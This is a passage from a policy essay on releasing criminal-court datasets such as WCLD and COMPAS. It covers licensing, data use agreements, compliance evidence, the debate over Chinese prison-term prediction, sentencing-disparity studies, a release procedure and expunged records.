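A court building its own tool would probably satisfy the non-commercial condition. This is less clear if it pays a contractor to train the model, because the contractor works for money. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, noticed the same gap in the licence of DukeMTMC, a dataset for tracking people across several cameras. They pointed out that government use is not "commercial" but can raise similar or greater ethical concerns. A court that downloaded WCLD from its official page would still have acknowledged the research-only limit, though it could get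 a copy elsewhere.

WCLD's terms don't restrain someone who retrains the model from Wisconsin's raw records, because that person doesn't need the dataset. Bulk access to the records requires a signed agreement and a paid annual subscription, according to *WCCA REST support*, a page from CCAP, the state courts' computing office. The $12,500 that Ash and colleagues paid would be a small expense for a software company.

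CCAP's *Wisconsin Court Data Subscription Agreement* (2022) gives the courts some information about their customers by asking applicants what each person with access will use the records for and how they will keep any published records up to date.

### Copyright in facts

In the United States, copyright protects original expression but not facts. Creative Commons' guidance on databases illustrates the difference with two cases. Courts found an alphabetical telephone directory too unoriginal to protect. They protected a directory of Chinese-American businesses that its publisher had organised in an original way. However, a rival directory that copied hundreds of its listings did not infringe, because it arranged them differently.

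Most of WCLD resembles the listings, because a defendant's age, charge and sentence are facts no matter who compiled them. The makers may have some copyright in their selection and arrangement of the columns, so republishing the whole file would be riskier than extracting a few columns to train a model. GPT-4's written explanations of the violence labels look more like protected text, but American copyright requires a human author.

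The licence restricts only uses that legally require permission. If a vendor is right that it took only facts, it can sell its model without breaking the non-commercial condition. WCLD's makers would have to show that the vendor used something they own.

The law is less settled for datasets that contain copyrighted writing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two rulings on training with copyrighted works. One partly accepted Meta's fair use defence, while the other rejected the same defence from ROSS Intelligence, a legal search company that had used case summaries from Westlaw, a legal publisher. WCLD consists mostly of codes and numbers, so its makers have a weaker copyright claim.

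In the EU, a database may be protected even if it contains only facts. The database right rewards the maker's investment by barring others from extracting a substantial part without permission. Creative Commons notes that few countries outside the EU have such a right, and gives Korea and Mexico as examples of those that do. EU law generally reserves the right for makers based in the EU, so a Swiss university such as ETH Zurich may not qualify.

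Creative Commons advises against non-commercial licences for databases meant for scholarly use, and that advice is sound for court records. A cautious university lawyer may forbid a useful project with an industrial partner because the line between commercial and non-commercial use is unclear, while a vendor uses the data anyway, relying on the weakness of the copyright.

### What a data use agreement adds

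A data use agreement is a contract, so it can restrict the use of facts. It can specify who may open the file, which project they may use it for and when they must delete it. It can also forbid using the data, or any model trained on the data, in decisions about defendants. Researchers who want Wisconsin's prison records, for example, must complete a request for confidential records and a research project agreement, according to J-PAL's *Wisconsin Department of Corrections Data*, an entry in the research network's catalogue of official records.

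If the institution signs as well as the researcher, the dataset's owner has a second party to complain to. The owner can cut off access, demand deletion or sue. A university that expects to need the archive again has good reason to make its staff comply, even if nobody would sue over a small breach.

To enforce a licence, the owner first has to discover the breach. Public Records' *KnT Data Source Requirements* (2024), a commercial supplier's contract terms, warns customers that some sources may include "control" or "salted" data to check compliance. Salted data contains planted records that the supplier can recognise later, such as a fictitious person. The makers of a file like WCLD could add ten different invented cases to each recipient's copy without affecting any serious analysis. If those cases turned up on a public website, the makers would know whose copy had leaked. They should mention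 the salting in the datasheet and keep a list of the false rows so that researchers can ask for their removal from published results.

Planted rows do little to help detect a model trained on the data, because ten cases among 1.5 million barely change its predictions. Someone who receives a leaked copy also has not agreed to any terms. An agreement therefore works best with gated access from the first day, before an open copy exists. It is too late to do this for WCLD's current version, which is already open, but its makers could use an agreement for later additions and for the key to the county codes.

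### Behavioural-use licences

A behavioural-use licence forbids the uses it lists, whoever the user is. The best-known family is the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which Contractor and colleagues designed. Jewitt and colleagues give surveillance and generating misinformation as examples of prohibited uses.

A criminal-justice dataset's licence could forbid using the data to help decide anyone's bail, sentence or parole. This fits its makers' concerns better than a non-commercial clause, because the objection to recidivism predictors has little to do with who profits. It would cover a court's free tool as well as a vendor's product, and still let a newspaper or company audit judges.

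Such a licence can also state whether its restrictions apply to models trained on the data. Peng and colleagues recommend that dataset makers specify this, and cite the Montreal Data License as one that lets them do so. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that machine-learning licences commonly require applications to include the original terms, even if their own code has a different licence. In principle, the ban on sentencing tools would then apply to a county that received the model from a lab and never saw the dataset.

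The main doubt is whether the terms can be enforced. If the licence depends on copyright, a user can argue that facts need no licence. Dataset makers can also write the terms as a contract, but then each user has to agree to it. Legal scholars Henderson and Lemley, whom Jewitt and colleagues cite, argue that many restrictions in AI terms of use are more legally fragile than conditions in the licence itself.

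Enforcing a licence also requires someone willing to sue. A university that gave its data away has lost no sales and would find it hard to justify the legal costs. A defendant scored by the forbidden tool has suffered the harm but is not a party to the licence. A state court that used the tool may be hard to sue, because US states are largely immune from copyright damages, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Allen v. Cooper* (2020).

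Even a ban that nobody enforces in court may have some effect. A county's lawyers usually check the licence of anything the county adopts, and "not for sentencing" is much easier to understand than "non-commercial". A defence lawyer could also show the ban to a judge as evidence that the data's makers thought the use unsound. Neither would stop officials who are determined to go ahead.

### Evidence on compliance

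The most detailed evidence comes from face and person recognition. Peng and colleagues chose three contested datasets, MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), and searched for papers that cited them or anything built from them. They read a sample of 946 papers and recorded which had used the data. They also found 41 kinds of derivatives, which were either altered versions of the datasets or models trained on them.

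The licence for MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of celebrity photographs, allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited distributing the data or derivatives. Researchers nevertheless found 21 GitHub repositories offering models trained on it. Three of the repositories' licences kept the non-commercial condition, and the other 18 allowed commercial use. A company that would hesitate to download the photographs could easily use one of those models.

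Peng and colleagues looked for evidence of how practitioners understood such licences and found 14 posts on discussion sites asking whether people could commercially use models trained on data licensed for non-commercial use. One person replied that nearly everyone assumed data licences did not apply to models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". The team called this evidence tentative and anecdotal. Neither forum posts nor a repository's licence can show whether companies or anyone else used a model commercially.

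LFW had no licence. In 2019, 12 years after its release, its website gained a disclaimer that nobody should use the dataset to conclude that an algorithm was suitable for commercial purposes. By then companies were its main users. Three of the 38 results posted on the site before 2014 were commercial, compared with 41 of the 49 posted after 2016. The team found four commercial systems that still advertised their LFW scores. The warning came too late to test whether an earlier one would have worked, but the case shows why makers need to keep monitoring how people use a dataset.

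Microsoft and Duke University took down MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC in April 2019. A roughly 20% sample of later citations still included 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in papers published in 2020, mostly through derivatives. A later study, *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023), found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in earlier research. The decline is encouraging, but the later search relied on Google and may have missed some projects.

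Larger studies have followed licences from datasets into models and software. Jewitt and colleagues (2025) collected details of about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, and linked popular models to about 136,000 software projects on GitHub. They grouped the licences into categories and checked which categories carried over from datasets to models and from models to software.

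| Step | Type of licence | Share that kept the type |
|---|---|---:|
| Dataset to model | Non-commercial | 20.7% |
| Dataset to model | Share-alike | 3.9% |
| Model to software | Non-commercial | 6.7% |
| Model to software | Machine-learning licence, often with behavioural restrictions | 0.4% |
| Model to software | Permissive, with few conditions beyond credit | 91.9% |

In 992 of the dataset-to-model links, the dataset had a licence of WCLD's type, both non-commercial and share-alike, while the model had a permissive one. These figures count licence labels, not forbidden uses, so they are weaker evidence against behavioural restrictions than they appear. A project may load a model from Hugging Face without redistributing it and use it for something harmless. The law is also unclear on whether a dataset's licence covers a model trained on it. Jewitt and colleagues judged that 17.5% of dataset-to-model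 links had conflicting licences, but the figure was 12.1% under an EU compatibility tool's rules and 1.4% under an earlier research team's rules.

In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues checked the files of 1,015 datasets with a permissive label and found that 96.5% did not include the full text of the licence. Very few had both the text and a copyright notice. The team traced 58 links from those few datasets to models and found that the notice had been kept in 16. They excluded Creative Commons licences, so the audit doesn't measure how often people follow WCLD's terms. But permissive licences require little more than keeping a notice, which takes almost no effort, and people who don't do that are unlikely to pass on a long list of forbidden uses.

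The audit also shows that a model trained on a restricted dataset would be hard to find. Only 7.1% of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 declared their training data, so a vendor that had trained on WCLD could leave this undisclosed without standing out.

Many warnings never get written. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023 and found that 7,433 of them, or 31%, had any text in their dataset card, the description on a dataset's main page. In the cards of the 100 most downloaded datasets, the section on social impact, biases and limits took up 2.1% of the text. Authors who completed this section wrote about 98 words on average.

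Datasets whose cards contained text received 95% of downloads, so most users had something to read. Yang and colleagues did not study whether people followed the advice in the cards. Hugging Face has also grown greatly since 2023, and habits may have changed.

### Reuse of the COMPAS data and WCLD

The COMPAS data are a closer comparison to WCLD. In 2021, Bao and colleagues advised researchers not to demonstrate new fairness methods on the data, and in 2022 Fabris and colleagues opposed using them in deployed tools. Researchers were still testing general methods on the data in 2026. Those tests don't go against the advice on deployment, because nobody scored a real defendant, but they show that the 2021 advice did not end the practice Bao and colleagues objected to.

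A few papers can't show whether the warnings reduced that habit. Researchers could repeat Fabris and colleagues' count of articles for the years after mid-2021 to see whether the share had fallen, and check how many authors mentioned the proxy label or ProPublica's follow-up mistake.

When a dataset is reused, its errors are passed on more reliably than warnings about them. FairGround's 6,172-row version of the ProPublica data comes from the file in which ProPublica kept too many people who reoffended, so anyone who uses it without a correction repeats the error. Barenstein explains the problem in a separate paper, but a researcher who takes the data from a collection of 44 datasets has little reason to look for it, especially when comparing average results across all of them.

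The terms have also become confused. The two datasheets for the file contradict each other on whether ProPublica set any conditions, and FairGround does not settle the question. Anyone maintaining a copy can therefore hardly pass on the right conditions. ProPublica could clarify the terms by adding a licence and a short warning to its GitHub page, though existing copies would not change.

WCLD has a clearer licence but a shorter history. In a 2022 study, three of its makers used parts of the data to create partly artificial datasets and examine how features such as missing outcomes affect fairness. They knew the records well, so their study can't show whether outsiders notice the limits. When WCLD's makers published the datasheet, they knew of no repository that linked to papers using the dataset.

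Those who release a dataset could track its use by giving each version a permanent identifier, asking users to cite it and listing the papers that do. Peng and colleagues found that none of the 38 face recognition datasets they checked had such an identifier, and only six of 60 sampled papers told readers where to get the data. For WCLD, a yearly search could also check whether each paper takes account of three limits: a court case is not the same as an offence, outcomes are missing after long sentences, and officials supplied the race labels.

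### Which measures restrain which users

The next table gives a judgement of how well each measure would work on the four users, assuming they want to use a recidivism model in court or supply one to a court.

| Measure | University lab | Vendor | Court building its own tool | User of the raw records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended-use statement | Often, if reviewers check | Rarely | Only if officials read it and agree | No |
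| WCLD's non-commercial licence | No, if the tool is free | Cautious companies only | No | No |
| Research-only acknowledgement | Probably | Perhaps | Perhaps, but a copy avoids it | No |
| Behavioural-use licence | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes, through its lawyers | No |
| Signed agreement with gated access | Yes | Yes, or it gets no data | Yes, or it gets no data | No |
| Conditions on the court's bulk records | Only if it subscribes | Only if it subscribes | Only if it subscribes | Yes, if they forbid the use |
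| Legal limits on scores at sentencing | Yes | Yes, by reducing demand | Yes | Yes |

University researchers are the easiest users to restrain, because they need publications and their institutions need continued access to data. Conferences could make more use of researchers' need to publish. Peng and colleagues suggest that programme committees require authors to name their datasets, justify the choice and certify that they followed the terms. A reviewer could then ask a team why it gave a county a model trained on research-only data. Peng and colleagues proposed these measures for people willing to cooperate and did not expect them to stop malicious users.

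A signed agreement restrains vendors and courts much more than any licence or warning attached to an open file, but these users don't need a researcher's dataset if the state sells the underlying records. Wisconsin's court system could forbid subscribers to its bulk data from using it to build sentencing tools, though journalists and researchers would need an exception for models that test such tools.

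A limit on how judges use scores has the widest reach because it applies whatever data the tool's developers used. The Loomis ruling already sets such a limit for COMPAS in Wisconsin. A county that trained its own model on WCLD would find it hard to justify giving its judges more freedom with that model's score than Loomis allows with COMPAS.

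## Whether the dataset should be released, restricted or never made

Warnings and licences do little to restrain some users once a dataset is public, so a team has most control before releasing it. Before deciding, the team should know who has reviewed the project, how easily someone could identify the defendants and what the labels leave out. It can publish the dataset, restrict access, keep the records private and publish only its findings, or abandon the project. Researchers disagree about how to choose, and one of their most detailed arguments concerns a dataset of Chinese criminal cases.

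### Predicting prison terms in China

*Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained to predict how many months a court would send a defendant to prison. Four of the five authors worked at Gridsum, a Beijing company. The team collected 238,749 criminal cases from a website run by China's Supreme People's Court and put the dataset on GitHub. Each case contains the prosecutors' accusation, the charges and the prison term for each charge, which ranges from one to 240 months.

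The model predicts a term for each charge, averages the sum of those terms with the longest single term, and caps the result at 240 months. In one case from the paper, a man fought in a bar and later bit a police officer. The court gave him 12 months for creating disturbances and 12 for obstructing public affairs. If the model had predicted both terms correctly, its total would have been (12 + 24) / 2 = 18 months.

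Chen and colleagues' model did better than its rivals but was still not very accurate. Its predicted total sentence matched the court's exactly in 8.6% of test cases and came within 20% in 40.4%. In the rest, it was off by more than 20%, which is over seven months on a three-year sentence. One reason is that the accusation can omit facts that affect the sentence, such as a recent earlier offence.

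In their ethics section, Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the model might learn past discrimination and that judges might rely on it too much. They nevertheless recommended using it in the "Review Phase", when other judges check a presiding judge's decision. The model would act as one more anonymous checker.

### The objections and the reply

Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020), in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, asked whether EMNLP, a major language-processing conference, should have published the paper by Chen and colleagues. They assessed the dataset with questions from datasheets and a similar template. Chen and colleagues had removed first names but left surnames and places, which could identify someone from a small town or an ethnic minority. Their paper mentioned no ethics review or contact with the defendants. Leins and colleagues also worried about how long a name can remain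 in a dataset. Language researchers still recognise Pierre Vinken, a businessman named in a collection of news sentences they have used for decades.

Leins and colleagues objected mainly to the model's "primary use", the one Chen and colleagues had proposed, rather than to dual use, the common worry that someone will turn a system made for one purpose to another. Even if the model only advised a court, someone would have to decide how much weight judges should give it. Leins and colleagues thought it arguable that courts should not use algorithms at all in decisions about a person's freedom.

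Leins and colleagues did not conclude that the conference should have rejected the paper. The conference's 2019 call for papers gave reviewers no ethical standard for such a decision, and they doubted that the association behind the conference should act as an ethical gatekeeper. They preferred to require documentation for new datasets and suggested a risk assessment for code and models. They also acknowledged that other researchers had already published similar datasets.

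In *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text* (2021), Tsarapatsanis, a legal scholar, and Aletras, a computer scientist who had worked on a dataset of human-rights judgments, defended the research. They argued that academic freedom has value of its own, which computing's codes of ethics neglect. In their view, reviewers should therefore presume that a project may go ahead unless its critics can show that harm is probable, not merely possible.

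Tsarapatsanis and Aletras also questioned the privacy standard behind the objections. They saw no reason why researchers elsewhere should have to follow the EU and Australia, which protect personal data more strictly than many other places. There is also an old tradition of treating public trials as a safeguard, because they let people see how the state uses its power to punish. The Chinese court had already published the judgments, so it was mostly responsible for any intrusion on privacy.

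The point about public trials is a good one, because outsiders cannot check how Chinese judges sentence if nobody may collect their judgments. But this supports studying the judgments more than it supports republishing defendants' surnames, which the model did not need.

The Supreme People's Court's website carries judgments from courts across the country, but both sides also wrote as if that court had decided the cases itself. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras inferred that the cases were final and almost certain to stay closed. COHUBICOL's *Chinese AI and Law dataset (CAIL2018)*, a description of a forerunner of Chen's dataset by a European research project on law and computing, reports that the forerunner's makers gathered 5.7 million criminal documents from the site, far more than one court could produce. Lower courts probably tried most of the defendants in Chen's data, so a higher court could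 still overturn some of their convictions.

Tsarapatsanis and Aletras considered the chance of harmful official use very small, perhaps "almost completely theoretical". They had seen no evidence that the Chinese authorities seriously intended to bring such a system into the courts, though they admitted they were not experts on China. They also treated the objection as one about dual use, although Chen and colleagues had recommended that courts use the model.

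### What Chinese courts have adopted

Chinese officials had shown interest in such systems well before 2021. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* (Guo and Yang, 2025) describes sentencing software that a district court in Shandong province developed with technology companies in 2006. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for AI in the courts, and the Supreme People's Court issued a plan for "smart courts". In April 2019, months before Chen's paper appeared, the state-owned *China Daily* reported that the high court in Hainan had introduced a system to standardise sentencing (Yuan, 2019). The system picks out the key facts of a case, analyses earlier decisions and drafts a judgment.

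The research was also connected to the court system through one of the makers of CAIL2018, who worked at the Supreme People's Court and, according to COHUBICOL, directed its information centre. The makers released the dataset for a competition in predicting charges and prison terms, and Chen and colleagues scored their model by the competition's official measure.

Several systems now suggest sentences to Chinese judges. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025) describes one in Shanghai, the 206 System, which learns from past cases. According to the University of Cologne's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026), it should eventually cover every criminal case in the city.

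A platform at the high court of Jiangsu province is even closer to what Chen and colleagues proposed. It predicts a sentence, compares it with the judge's and issues a warning if the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 20%, Chen's model would have issued a warning in about 60% of its test cases, even though Chen and colleagues treated the court's sentence as correct in all of them. Jiangsu has its own model, which may be more accurate, and its threshold may be higher.

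China Daily's *Chinese courts must implement AI system by 2025* (2022) reports that the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines requiring courts to develop a competent AI system within about two years, but prohibiting AI from replacing the judge's decision. Judges may disregard its recommendations, but one who gets a warning about an unusual sentence may find it safer to choose a more typical one. Time pressure could have the same effect. Zheng (2026) reports that judges in Shenzhen, where an AI system helps with court work generally, handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, up by 249 in a year. Dozens more cities are due to get the system.

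Tsarapatsanis and Aletras were therefore wrong to think official use of this kind was remote. But courts would probably have built these systems without Chen's paper, because they had been developing sentencing software since 2006 and hold fuller records than any published dataset. Adoption also does not prove that defendants have received worse sentences. Testing this would require court data to compare similar cases decided with and without the software.

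Independent research on prison-term prediction can also help defendants. A lawyer whose client's sentence triggered a warning could cite Chen's results to show how often such predictions are wrong. A better version of the paper would have kept the accuracy figures and error analysis, removed surnames and identifying places from the dataset, and advised courts against using the model.

The dispute also suggests a fairer way to divide the burden of proof. Researchers can't prove that nobody will misuse their work, but they can search for official plans and similar products before releasing it. A team that reads Chinese and recommends its own model to courts is better placed to make that search than reviewers in York or Melbourne.

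### Four arguments about using the data

Bao and colleagues advise against using criminal-justice data as a generic benchmark, partly because of how machine-learning researchers choose it. Researchers sometimes have less than a week to run a new experiment for reviewers, so they use whatever dataset is easy to get. They also risk rejection if they leave out a popular one. One of Bao's co-authors had reviewed several papers that treated a prediction of high risk as the outcome a defendant would want, because the dataset labelled it "positive". The team suggests that reviewers ask for a well-designed simulation when a paper has no real connection with criminal justice.

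Bao and colleagues still encourage using criminal-justice data to study criminal justice itself, preferably with researchers who know the field, and to test when an algorithm's assumptions fail. For someone planning a release, this means considering which researchers the file will attract. A tidy file with a ready-made outcome column suits researchers who want a quick benchmark. If the main purpose is to replace the COMPAS data as a benchmark, Bao and colleagues' advice counts against release, however many rows the new file has.

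Zilka and colleagues considered keeping quiet about such datasets but decided against it. They argued that responsible research can reveal bias in software that looks harmless, and that openness encourages debate about the proper limits of machine learning, "thus counteracting misuse". What happened with the COMPAS data partly supports them. Barenstein could discover ProPublica's mistake about follow-up periods only because the file was available. But other researchers went on using the uncorrected version, so open debate doesn't reliably change what people do. Zilka and colleagues were also writing about datasets that were already public, and publicising an existing file adds less risk than linking millions of court records to make a new one.

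Ash and colleagues argue that some flaws, such as the gap between convictions and crime, will remain no matter how carefully anyone collects the data. They conclude that researchers need access to such datasets to study these limits, and that the results of this research might include "critically rethinking the use of algorithms in the first place".

The argument that researchers need a dataset to study its flaws works better for some flaws than for others. Researchers can use WCLD to test how assumptions about missing outcomes affect a fairness result, or how well a model trained on cases from 2005 performs on cases from 2018. They can't use it to find out how many offences never reached court, because none of its columns records them. The argument also shows only that some researchers need the data, and they could be required to apply for it.

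In *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues think rejecting language technology in law might be a moral failure, like withholding a new medical treatment, because it could make legal help much faster and cheaper. But they oppose automating judges, who must make contested moral decisions and justify them to the public. They would like researchers to work more on tools for lawyers, sometimes with the same datasets. A defence lawyer might, for instance, search Chen's cases for lighter sentences given for similar conduct. A dataset's maker could encourage this use by supplying a search tool for lawyers instead of a prison-term benchmark.

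### Refusing to build, and studying the powerful

Many abolitionist critics, who want to replace prisons and policing, reject the idea that better data could make crime prediction acceptable. *Studying Up*, a 2020 paper by Chelsea Barabas and others, argues that fairness researchers spend too much time on defendants, who have little power, and too little on the officials who make decisions about them. The same year, the Coalition for Critical Technology, a group of researchers and activists, wrote an open letter opposing a planned publication that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. The coalition asked publishers to reject all such work, arguing that records of criminality reflect racist policing and courts, so no technical improvement could make the predictions fair.

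Bao and colleagues point out that a designer who tries to improve risk assessment may reduce harm now, but also treats the existing system as worth reforming. They do not take sides between reform and abolition, but a team that builds a dataset for this purpose has taken a position on that question, even if it did not mean to.

The case for refusal is strongest when the proposed task cannot be done soundly, as with predicting criminality from faces. It is weaker for court records in general, because critics of prisons need them too. For example, official records are needed to demonstrate the racial gap in Wisconsin, which incarcerates 2,742 of every 100,000 Black residents and 230 of every 100,000 white residents, according to figures cited in *Judging Disparities* (Ash and Marangon, 2024).

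Studying officials requires different columns from predicting what defendants will do. The Chicago Police Department dataset in Zilka's survey covers about 35,000 officers and includes complaints against them, the results of investigations and any sanctions. WCLD is less suitable for studying officials because it identifies judges and defendants' postal areas by code, and its makers offer researchers the key only to the postal areas. A team following Barabas's advice would instead name the judges, who exercise public power in open court, and give less detail about where defendants live.

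### What studies of sentencing disparities needed

A Norwegian investigation shows how much such records can reveal. Journalists at NRK, the national broadcaster, collected 9,019 district court verdicts between March 2022 and December 2023, about half the verdicts in similar cases over the two years. NRK then worked with the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, whose *Norway's criminal justice system is regularly hailed as a model* describes how the journalists matched defendants and judges to tax and population records by name, birth year and postcode. They then compared prison sentences, accounting for the offence, circumstances such as a confession, and the characteristics of the defendant and judge.

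Among people convicted of driving under the influence of drugs, the lowest income group received prison sentences twice as long, on average, as the highest. Yet nearly the same share of each group had an equivalent blood-alcohol level above 1.2, the point at which the law recommends an unconditional prison sentence. Women received sentences about 24 days shorter than comparable men. A 65-year-old judge imposed sentences about 51 days longer than a 35-year-old judge did in otherwise similar cases.

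These are associations, and the crimes may have differed in ways the journalists could not measure. For example, women convicted of theft may have stolen less. But the income gap remained when the journalists analysed drug-driving cases separately and accounted for the type of drug and the equivalent blood-alcohol level. This evidence is strong enough to justify examining more closely how Norwegian judges use their discretion.

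Lighthouse Reports published the code and results but withheld the dataset, citing European data-protection law and social norms about privacy in criminal cases. Norwegians learned about the disparity without being able to download their neighbours' convictions and incomes. However, outsiders can't rerun the code on the same records. The journalists could reduce this problem by letting an independent statistician repeat the analysis in their offices.

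In Wisconsin, Ash and Marangon studied about 900,000 cases with Black or white defendants and 564 judges. Most courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, which helps separate a judge's influence from differences between cases. The researchers looked up each judge's race and compared defendants with similar charges and predicted risk of reoffending. They found no evidence that judges were biased against defendants of the other race. But Black judges who handled many cases with Black defendants were harsher on them, perhaps because they worried about their group's reputation.

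If prejudice at sentencing doesn't explain Wisconsin's racial gap, training judges to be less prejudiced may do little to close it, and the findings could prevent that well-meant mistake. However, the risk measure counts recorded new cases, so it could hide some bias introduced at earlier stages, such as policing.

Ash and Marangon also suggest that individual risk scores might reduce racial gaps caused by stereotypes or lack of information, if courts used them responsibly. Both helped make WCLD, which its five makers had released for academic research only. A team should therefore agree on its position on court use before release, because its members may later disagree with the statement they published or with one another.

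The studies in Norway and Wisconsin both relied on records with names, which would be unsuitable for an open file. The table compares these studies with other uses of such data.

| Work | Benefit | Data needed | Did it depend on an open download? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProPublica's audit of COMPAS | Revealed unequal error rates | Named scores and court records | No |
| Barenstein's correction | Showed that the file overstated recidivism | The published rows | No, if he could have applied for access |
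| The Norwegian investigation | Revealed longer sentences for poorer defendants | Named verdicts, tax and population records | No |
| The study of Wisconsin judges | Tested for racial bias between judges and defendants | Court records with judges' names | No |
| A quick test of a new fairness method | Shows how the method performs on one more file | Any convenient dataset | Often, though a simulation may do |

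The harms come largely from open release. Anyone can search an open file for a neighbour, and a county can use it to train a sentencing tool that wrongly flags more than a hundred people in every thousand. These harms are mostly predictions, while most of the benefits in the table have already happened. But researchers and journalists obtained the most important benefits without an open file, so a team can often keep the benefits and avoid much of the risk by restricting access.

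Restricting a dataset can also keep out critics and people without an academic post, so the case for it depends on a fair and reasonably quick way to apply for access.

### France's limit on profiling judges

Article 33 of France's 2019 justice reform bans automated analysis of identifiable judges and court clerks. It forbids people to reuse identifying information to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how judges and clerks do their work. Leins and colleagues describe the ban more broadly, as covering any judge's decision, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. Researchers may still analyse sentences from French courts in other ways, such as by comparing those for two kinds of theft.

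There are reasonable arguments for giving judges some protection. A ranking of lenient judges could expose them to harassment, help lawyers steer cases towards them or push them to imitate their colleagues. But a judge's record may be the best evidence a defendant has of unequal treatment. Ash and Marangon needed judges' names to find out their race, and the Norwegian journalists needed them to find out their ages. Anyone who repeated either study with French judges would risk prosecution.

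Tsarapatsanis and Aletras mention the French ban as a local rule that should not automatically bind researchers elsewhere. That seems right for a team outside France studying Wisconsin's courts. A court could address the risk of harassment more directly by allowing research on named judges while restricting rankings or the publication of home addresses.

### A procedure for deciding

The following steps keep Tsarapatsanis and Aletras's presumption in favour of research, but do not extend it to publishing other people's records.

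1. Write down the question and try to answer it without a new file. Published totals, an existing archive or simulated data may be enough.
2. Name the most obvious use of the file, including any use the team recommends. If the team would forbid that use and the file has little other value, don't make it.
3. Search for likely adopters in court plans, government contracts and companies' products, and put the results in the datasheet.
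4. List what the file would add to existing public records, both for someone looking up a neighbour and for an agency building a tool.
5. Ask defence lawyers and people with criminal records to argue against release. Give at least one person outside the team the power to delay it.
6. Choose the narrowest access that still lets others obtain the benefit and check the work. The team might publish only findings and code, admit named applicants, or release a less detailed version to everyone.
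7. Begin with that level of access and set a date to reconsider it.

The last step matters because a team can lift restrictions later but can't recall a file once it's public. OpenAI took this approach in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to write propaganda. It released larger versions in stages over nine months while it studied misuse with other organisations, and published the largest after finding little misuse. A dataset about defendants may need a longer trial period, since a county could take years to buy and adopt a sentencing tool.

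#### A file like WCLD

Research on how Wisconsin's judges sentence people is useful, and it needs real records. Aggregated figures can't show how two judges treat similar defendants, and simulated cases would only reflect the assumptions of whoever made them. The team therefore has good reason to build the dataset.

The recidivism column is harder to justify, because releasing it encourages people to build a predictor. Researchers who study the limits of prediction need it, but they can apply for it. The team should therefore leave it out of the open version, which already makes sense to keep coarse for privacy. That version would also omit the code linking a person's cases, so users couldn't easily work out who returned to court. Approved researchers and journalists would get the detailed version, with judges' names, after agreeing not to use it in decisions about defendants.

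Restricting access to the detailed version wouldn't stop a company from buying Wisconsin's court records and building the same columns, but it would deny a county a ready-made training file and give students looking for a benchmark less reason to choose this dataset. If the team can't handle applications, it should deposit the detailed version with an archive. If no archive will take it, the team should release only the open version.

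#### A named arrest file

Suppose a team obtains a county's arrest log, with names, dates of birth and charges, to find out whether prosecutors drop cases against some groups more often than against others. The team needs the names to match arrests to court records, as ProPublica and the Norwegian journalists did. After that, few users need to see the names.

Releasing arrest records openly would do more damage than releasing conviction records. Some of the people arrested were never charged, and a landlord who finds a name in the file may not notice or care about that. Even if the county already publishes its arrest log, a downloadable copy would keep every arrest searchable after the county removed the entry.

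The team should make the linked file, keep the names in a separate secure store and publish its findings and code. Other researchers could apply for a restricted version with random identifiers. The team could ask an independent auditor to check the matching by comparing a random sample with the original records. Once that check and any planned follow-up are complete, the team should delete the names. But it could include prosecutors' names in the restricted version where the law allows, because their decisions are the subject of the study.

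#### A set of mugshots

Removing names does little to protect the people in a mugshot dataset, because their faces still identify them. Someone could use a face-search service to recover many of the names. Police usually take mugshots at booking, so the dataset would also include people who were never convicted.

A team that wants to predict criminality from faces should stop at the second step. A model trained to separate mugshots from ordinary portraits could score well by recognising a plain background, harsh lighting or an unhappy expression. Even with identical lighting, it could learn only what people arrested by the police look like. More images wouldn't solve either problem.

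A better reason to want the images is that police use face recognition on mugshots, and the public should know whether it makes more mistakes about some groups. But researchers can measure this without distributing anyone's photograph. NIST, the US standards agency, asks developers to submit their software and runs it on images, including mugshots, that it does not release. A university team could ask a police force or a state laboratory to test software in the same way and publish the error rates. The team should not make its own collection, even for restricted access, because copies of withdrawn face datasets have stayed in use for years and the people in them cannot change their faces.

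## Corrections, expunged records and withdrawal

In a hypothetical case, a Wisconsin judge sentenced a 20-year-old woman to three years' probation for theft in November 2018 and ordered the clerk to expunge the conviction if she completed it. She did, and the clerk took the case off the public record in November 2021. Ash and colleagues had finished downloading their data nine months earlier, so WCLD would have included her conviction when it came out in 2023 and would still include it today.

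An appeal court may overturn a conviction, or a judge may seal a record, years after a dataset is published. The dataset's maintainer then has to find out about the change, correct the data and tell users.

### What disappears from the court website

Few people in Wisconsin qualify for expungement. WisLawHelp's *What's On Your Criminal Record* explains that it covers certain misdemeanours and lower-level felonies committed before the age of 25, and that the defendant must ask for it at sentencing. According to a Waukesha County brochure, a court can't expunge a case that ended in dismissal or acquittal, because there is no conviction to remove. The court website removes those cases two years after the final order, but anyone can still ask to see the file at the clerk's office.

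Under the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Retention and Maintenance of Court Records*, a clerk who carries out an expungement order seals the case file and deletes the electronic record, except for the case number and financial entries. A search on the website then finds nothing. The Wisconsin Director of State Courts takes no responsibility for notifying people who downloaded the record earlier, so they have to check for themselves whether it is still current.

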